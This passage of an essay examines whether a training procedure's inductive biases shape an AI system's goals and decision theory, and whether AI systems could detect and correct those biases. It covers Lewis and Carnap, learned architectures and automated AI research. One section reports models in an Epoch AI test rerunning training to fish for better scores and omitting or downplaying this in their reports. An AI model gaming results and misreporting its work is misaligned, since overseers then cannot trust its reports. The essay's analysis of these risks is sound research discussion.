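Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory, a trend Oesterheld and colleagues had reported earlier. This is further evidence that the transformer design does not fix a model's decision theory, but more capable models usually differ from less capable ones in both learner and data. The attitudes may also come from philosophical texts in the training data, and they might not affect what a model does.

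### Variation between training runs

Developers can repeat a training run and change only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights, the order of the data and other chance events. If a trait varies widely between seeds, the learner and the data together determine only how likely each version of the trait is.

The results differ from task to task. Langosco and colleagues saw the same wrong goals across several seeds. Hubinger describes a study of BERT, an early language model from Google, in which some copies fine-tuned on the same data generalized alike and others generalized very differently. He adds that reinforcement learning sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails with the same setup. In contrast, small networks trained long enough on an arithmetic task settle on the exact solution.

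If goals vary between seeds, a system retrained from scratch might lose a bad goal or acquire one by chance. This would be compatible with a fixed prior, which gives only probabilities. Agreement between seeds wouldn't confirm premise 4, because the runs share their data as well as their learner, and either could explain the agreement.

### Separating the learner from the data

The game experiments support a limited version of premise 4, in which the learner helps select a goal when the reward leaves several open. To find out how much it contributes, researchers would need to train several learners on each of several datasets, with many seeds for each combination. Four learners, four datasets and ten seeds would take 160 runs. The score of each run on a test of goals or decisions could then be split up as

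score = average + learner effect + data effect + interaction + seed variation

If premise 4 is right, the learner effect should be large, and each learner should tend towards the same goals whatever the dataset. A large data effect would support Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' emphasis on data. A large interaction would mean that a learner's effect depends on the dataset, so the learner would have no general bias towards one goal over another. The conflicting results on shape and colour already suggest this.

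An experiment would need training data that rewards at least two goals equally and tests that set those goals against each other. For decision theory, agents could train only on games against partners whose choices are independent of their own, where evidential and causal reasoning lead to the same action. The test would then pair each agent with a copy of itself. With language models, researchers would also have to remove discussions of decision theory and older models' outputs from the training text, since a model could learn its answers from either.

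Training maze agents like Brown and Young's from scratch 160 times is feasible, but they are too simple to scheme. Training models that can reason about Newcomb's problem that many times would take far more compute. Fine-tuning copies of a single existing model would take much less, but every copy would start with the preferences that model had already acquired.

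## Could an AI system find and correct the bias of the procedure that trained it?

A system might notice and repair a fault it acquired from its learner. According to Premise 5, it would not, by analogy with a Bayesian agent that sees no reason to replace its prior. The analogy is good for faults in a system's goals but poor for faults that make its predictions worse. A Bayesian agent judges other priors by its own probabilities, whereas a trained network could run two learners on the same data and measure which one predicts better. AI systems already do some research of this kind, mostly where success is easy to measure.

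### Why a prior endorses itself

Suppose an agent gives an event a probability of 0.9, and scores each forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is zero, for a forecast that was certain and right. A forecast of 0.9 scores −0.105 if the event happens and −2.303 if it doesn't. By the agent's own probabilities, its forecast will score on average

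0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) = −0.33

A forecast of 0.5 scores −0.69 whatever happens, so the agent expects to do better with its own. The same is true for any other forecast. If p is the agent's probability distribution and q is a rival's, the agent expects its own forecast to beat the rival's by

the sum over all outcomes x of p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

This sum is never negative, and it is zero only if q and p are the same.

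The agent's confidence is no evidence that it is right. If the true chance is 0.5, its forecast really averages

0.5 × (−0.105) + 0.5 × (−2.303) = −1.20

which is much worse than the −0.69 it turned down.

A long record of similar events would move the agent towards 0.5, unless it had started out certain that the chance was 0.9.

Self-endorsement also depends on how the agent measures accuracy. Suppose it uses the absolute distance between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. If its forecast is 0.9, it expects an average error of 0.18 from that forecast but only 0.10 from a forecast of 1, so it would prefer a rival that is certain the event will happen. Scoring rules under which an agent always expects its own probabilities to score best, such as the logarithm and the squared error, are called proper.

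### Lewis's search for a single immodest method

Lewis hoped that self-assessment might narrow the choice of inductive methods. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) he argued that nobody can consistently trust a method that rates a rival as more accurate, because anyone who trusted it should switch to the rival. He compared such a method to a consumer magazine that rates a competing magazine above itself. A method must therefore be immodest, meaning that it rates itself at least as accurate as any rival, to earn what he called "stable trust". Immodesty isn't sufficient, because an unreliable method can also rate itself highly. For example, a fortune-teller who consults a crystal ball about whether crystal balls are reliable may well see that they are.

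He tested the idea on a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Suppose n things have been observed, n_i of them belong to kind i, and there are k kinds in all. The probability that the next thing belongs to kind i is then

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

This is the proportion of kind i after adding λ imaginary observations, divided equally among the kinds. The number λ determines how much real evidence it takes to move the forecast away from an even split. With two colours of ball, and a sample of nine red and one blue, the forecasts are:

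| λ | Probability that the next ball is red |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 2/3 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 83.3% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 50.4% |

Lewis measured accuracy by the mean squared error of a method's estimates of the true proportions, averaged over small samples from the whole population. Each value of λ gives its own estimate of how accurate every other value would be. The value λ′ with the highest estimated accuracy is

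λ′ = (1 − E) / (E − 1/k)

where E is the estimated sum of the squared proportions. In a large population, E is also the estimated chance that two randomly chosen things are of the same kind.

For λ = 2 and the sample of nine red and one blue, E is 0.744 and λ′ is 1.05, so someone who trusted λ = 2 should switch to 1.05. Repeating the calculation from λ = 1.05 gives 0.77, then 0.70, and the sequence converges to 2/3, the only value for which λ′ equals λ. Lewis proved that every sample has exactly one such "immodest" λ.

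This looked like a way to choose a method using only the evidence and the method's own estimates. But if the sample is empty or contains only one kind, the immodest value is λ = 0. After a single red ball, the λ = 0 method gives a probability of 1 that the next ball is red, and Lewis considered it clearly unreasonable to be certain on so little evidence.

With no evidence, his equations reduce to λ′ = λ(N − 1)/(N + λ), where N is the size of the population. For N = 1,000 and λ = 2, λ′ is 1.994. Each switch changes the method only slightly, but λ approaches zero with repeated switching. Lewis still required immodesty and suspected that the measure of accuracy was at fault.

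Stephen Spielman replied in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* (1972) that Lewis had made a conceptual error in setting up the equations. Spielman argued that once the error is corrected, all the admissible λ-methods are immodest, so the test is useless for choosing between them. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), Lewis described the correction as a rule that estimates of accuracy should ignore circumstances the evidence has ruled out.

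In the ball example, Lewis's measure rated each method on all sorts of samples, as if nobody had seen the nine red balls and the blue one. Under λ = 2, those ten balls are evidence that the population is mostly red, and a method with a smaller λ would learn this faster if it started again with no data. But the person choosing a method has already seen the ten balls. If they trust λ = 2 and only need to predict the next ball, they expect a forecast of 83.3% for red to have the lowest squared error, for the same reason that the agent above preferred 0.9.

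In 1971 Lewis had already considered counting only samples that include the evidence in hand. He thought the change might be sensible but would still leave λ = 0 as the only immodest method before any evidence arrived. In the 1974 paper he credited Spielman with a proof that the change makes every λ-method immodest on any evidence. Self-assessment then no longer gives the absurd result that favours λ = 0, but it also can't be used to choose a prior. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that agents with different priors would each keep their own.

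### A disposition of the learner is not a belief of the network

The agent in these arguments uses its prior to estimate how good its prior is. A trained network doesn't have to use the bias of its training process to evaluate that bias. The bias makes training produce some functions more often than others, but the network need not assign those functions a higher probability of being true.

A language model trained with Adam can read the experiments comparing Adam with SGD and report their results correctly. Similarly, a person who can't hear the difference between two sounds in a foreign language can still see it in a plot of the recording. Knowing about a bias makes it possible to look for a correction, although the knowledge alone doesn't remove the bias.

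Experiments can also provide evidence against a bias without relying on that bias. A researcher can compare two learners by training each on part of the data and scoring both on examples held back from training. If their forecasts score −1.20 and −0.69 on enough examples, the second learner is better on data of that kind, whatever the first one's function prior was. An AI system could run the same comparison, so premise 5 is probably false for faults that cause measurable errors, provided the system can do the research competently.

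The bias can still affect the choice of tests. Shah and colleagues' networks classified images by the digit at the top and ignored the vehicle below. If the digit always matches the vehicle in the held-out images, a learner that uses only digits and one that uses only vehicles could both score 100%. Telling them apart requires images in which the two conflict, and a system that had learned to use only digits might not include any. Shuffling each part of the image in turn would reveal the problem without a lucky guess, but it would still require a list of parts to shuffle.

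The system also has to decide what the results mean for untested cases. If the procedure that trained it made it favour certain explanations, it might favour them here too. The same procedure would then have produced both the fault and the system looking for it, which isn't true when an outside researcher finds the fault.

### Faults that are not faults by the system's own standards

Measurement helps much less with goals, because an AI system can measure how well it achieves a goal but needs some standard to decide whether the goal is bad. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would fix itself according to "its current conception of what counts as a 'flaw.'" A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined doesn't necessarily become kinder,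 and may well become more dangerous.

The supplement allows that a reflecting AI might change its goals, for instance to settle a conflict between two of its drives. But its existing drives would determine the result, and it could lose good traits as well as bad ones. For example, an AI with something like human curiosity might replace that curiosity with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth.

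An AI that wants to make paperclips has a reason to correct a bias that makes it misjudge the strength of steel, because it would make fewer paperclips if its predictions were bad. It has no such reason to correct a bias that led training to give it that goal. It might understand how the bias did this and still prefer to stay as it is. Premise 5 is therefore strongest for biases that affect an AI's goals, but this is also where premise 4 is weakest, because no experiment has yet shown how much a learner's bias contributes to the goals of advanced systems.

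Decision theory falls in between. Suppose an agent using causal decision theory expects Newcomb's predictor to examine it tomorrow. It can gain by making itself a one-boxer today, because this will cause the predictor to put the large sum in that box. If the predictor examined it yesterday, the change can't affect what is in the box, so the agent sees no benefit. Reflection would correct some of what an evidential reasoner regards as a mistake and leave the rest. The resulting rule is the "son of CDT" that Yudkowsky counted among the stable ones.

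All of this assumes a system with settled standards and the ability to act on them. The language models that Kundu and colleagues tested changed their choices with the wording of the question, so they may not have a settled decision theory to preserve. Reflection might then change their standards somewhat, in a direction that depends on what they had read and how the question was presented.

### Learning a new architecture from data

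Researchers have shown that a search on held-out data can improve parts of the learner itself. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, started with a small transformer of the GPT-2 type and replaced its main non-linear functions with adjustable ones. One of these was GELU, the activation function. A layer that uses it computes

W′φ(Wx + b) + b′

where x is the input, W, W′, b and b′ are weights, and φ is the activation function. Teney and colleagues replaced the usual fixed φ with a chain of straight segments whose joints could move, so it could become almost any curve. They did something similar with softmax, the function that attention uses to decide how much each position in the text counts.

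Their method has two stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the weights on one part of the data and the curves on another part, often about 20% of the total. Several networks with different random starting weights train in parallel and share the same curves, which keeps the curves from specializing to one set of weights. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the curves, discard all the weights and train a new network from scratch. The curves are now part of the architecture, so their contribution remains when the weights are randomly reset.

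On short algorithmic tasks, networks with the new curves learned four-digit addition and nested sums in modular arithmetic two to three times faster than the standard transformer. On the modular sums, the standard transformer fitted its training examples but made errors on new ones, and the new curves fixed this. Results also varied much less between random seeds on some tasks.

However, a new design found for one algorithmic task seldom helped with another unless the two were closely related, such as adding numbers written forwards and adding numbers written backwards. Many of the designs did worse than the standard transformer on other tasks.

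The gains for language were smaller but carried over better to other datasets. On a collection of simple children's stories, the best new designs changed next-token prediction accuracy by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points across 12 model sizes, improving it in 11. The gains were somewhat larger for computer code than for English, and designs found for one text dataset worked about as well on others. Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard transformer is much closer to optimal for language than for algorithms. Their models were tiny compared with current language models, and they note that differences between architectures may vanish with more data.

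The copying task shows how the choice of test determines the correction. Standard transformers that learn to repeat short sequences fail completely on longer ones. The researchers first added an existing method of marking positions, which helped a little. They then adjusted the weights on sequences of 2 to 10 tokens and adjusted the curves on sequences of 2 to 15. New networks with these curves were more accurate on longer sequences, though still far from perfect. This worked because the researchers already knew that length was the problem and used data that would expose it.

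The search could also stay close to its starting point. In the language tasks, curves that started flat ended up looking like short bursts of a sine wave, while curves that started as GELU stayed similar to it and performed between the original and the best new designs. A learner that searches for its own replacement may likewise find only a slight improvement on itself.

The same group had studied the simplicity bias directly in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025). They learned new activation functions for several kinds of task and found that the usual simplicity bias was close to ideal for image classification. Activation functions that favoured more complex solutions did better on tabular data, some regression tasks and cases of shortcut learning. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) distinguishes further among image tasks. Whether a simplicity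 bias is a fault therefore depends on the task, and to correct its own bias, a system would need to know which tasks mattered.

Machines have also discovered learning rules. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues used the experience of many agents in many environments to learn the rule by which an agent updates its behaviour and predictions. The rule beat all existing ones on a standard set of Atari games, and it beat several leading human-designed algorithms on tests not used to discover it. Unlike the learned activation functions, which change the architecture, this rule changes how the learner is optimized.

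In both cases, people designed the outer search, chose the tasks and defined success. The outer search has its own biases, and so would any further search used to correct them. This regress does little harm where the final test is good, because a design that scores well on it is better for that purpose however the search found it. The regress matters for behaviour the test doesn't cover, where the outer search's biases still influence the result.

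### How far AI systems can do this now

To correct its own learner, an AI system would also have to do the researchers' part. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an early test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. The benchmark was a human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

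GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Its technique also slowed training, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could not match the human method's result, even though their training data probably included the method.

The models' reports are a more direct problem for self-correction. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, and the records show they recognized that this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's report did not mention its reruns.

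If ten reruns of a useless technique have scores that follow a bell curve, the best score will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Held-out data can provide evidence against a bias only if whoever runs the test reports the results honestly, and here human researchers had to check everything.

AI systems do better when the problem can be measured reliably. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and checked the model's scores on public tests of the fault. The best methods substantially reduced the faults and also worked on a held-out test, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to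 4.7 times as large. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

This is the best evidence against a general form of premise 5, because AI systems found and applied corrections to harmful dispositions in a model. But people had already identified the faults and built the tests. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly for that reason, and contrast them with problems where only fallible human judgement can decide whether a fix worked. Also, the agents changed an existing model's behaviour and did not redesign the learner that would train the next one.

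*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar divide. In each of its two case studies, agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. They completed the engineering without help, but the paper's original authors rejected the results. Choosing a new architecture or optimizer for the solutions it favours is closer to answering these open questions than to raising a score.

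Most of the important changes to learners have so far come from people. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* uses a public contest whose goal is to train a small language model as fast as possible. People working on this contest developed the Muon optimizer in October 2024, which cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The contest's records list AI systems as contributors to only four of the recent improvements. The contest rewards only speed, so neither people nor AI systems would get credit for noticing that a faster optimizer favours worse solutions.

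AI's share of the work is growing quickly. The evaluation organization METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the speed-up estimated from benchmark scores alone was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

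We can't tell from a doubled rate of progress on well-specified tasks which parts of the learner changed, or whether anyone examined the inductive biases those changes introduced. Faster progress could even make such checks rarer, if new designs arrive faster than people can study them.

AI systems also increasingly choose what to work on. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's statement that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in Claude's incremental research. Anthropic added that no AI system can yet design its own successor without human help. If these systems also come to choose the tests for new learners, their blind spots will have more effect on which faults anyone finds.

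### Would a biased learner learn to defer?

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky offers a way to avoid relying on the system's own standards. He thought it more promising to build a system that aims to adopt whatever prior and decision theory people would endorse after reflection than to try to work out the right ones in advance. Such a system would have a reason to replace its current prior if people judged another one better.

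He mainly argued that developers need systems to defer to people about values anyway, and that the same techniques should work for priors and decision theories. He also considered the objection that a bad provisional prior might cause a disaster before anyone could replace it, but did not find it convincing, especially for systems that carry out individual actions on a user's behalf instead of pursuing a long-term goal of their own. He argued that the safeguards such systems need anyway would prevent some exotic failures, and that others, such as Pascal's mugging, don't seem to come up.

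Deference would probably be stable once a system had it. An agent with the goal of following human judgement has a reason to build successors with the same goal. But an agent with a slightly wrong version of deference has a reason to pass on that version too, so the version that training produces is very important.

Suppose developers train a system on 10,000 questions about which assumptions or methods to use, each with the answer a person gave when asked. They want it to learn the rule "choose what people would endorse after reflection". If reflection would change 1% of the answers, that rule fits 9,900 of them, while the rule "choose what people say when asked" fits all 10,000. The data therefore favour the wrong rule, and more data of the same kind would favour it more strongly.

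Developers could ask some people to spend a week on a question and train the system on their final answers. This would teach it to predict what people conclude after a week of reflection, but not what they would conclude after years of thought or with knowledge that nobody has yet. For those cases, the learner's bias would again help determine how the system extends the pattern. The system might extend it correctly, since networks often continue the patterns in their data, but nobody could check this against the right answers.

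Deciding when to ask a human is another difficulty. Suppose asking counts as a loss of 1 unit and a serious mistake as a loss of 1,000. To keep losses low, a system should ask whenever it estimates that the chance of a mistake is above 0.1%. Now suppose that in an unfamiliar situation the true chance is 5% but the system estimates 0.01%. It won't ask, and its expected loss is 50 units instead of 1. A system that uses its own probabilities to decide when to defer can therefore fail to defer when those probabilities are wrong.

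Developers could reduce this risk with a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the system's confidence, such as requiring people to approve every change to the architecture, the optimizer or the data for the next training run. Those people would need to understand the changes well enough to judge them, and they may depend on AI systems for the evidence. They could at least choose some of the tests themselves and have a system with a different learner and different training data repeat the rest.
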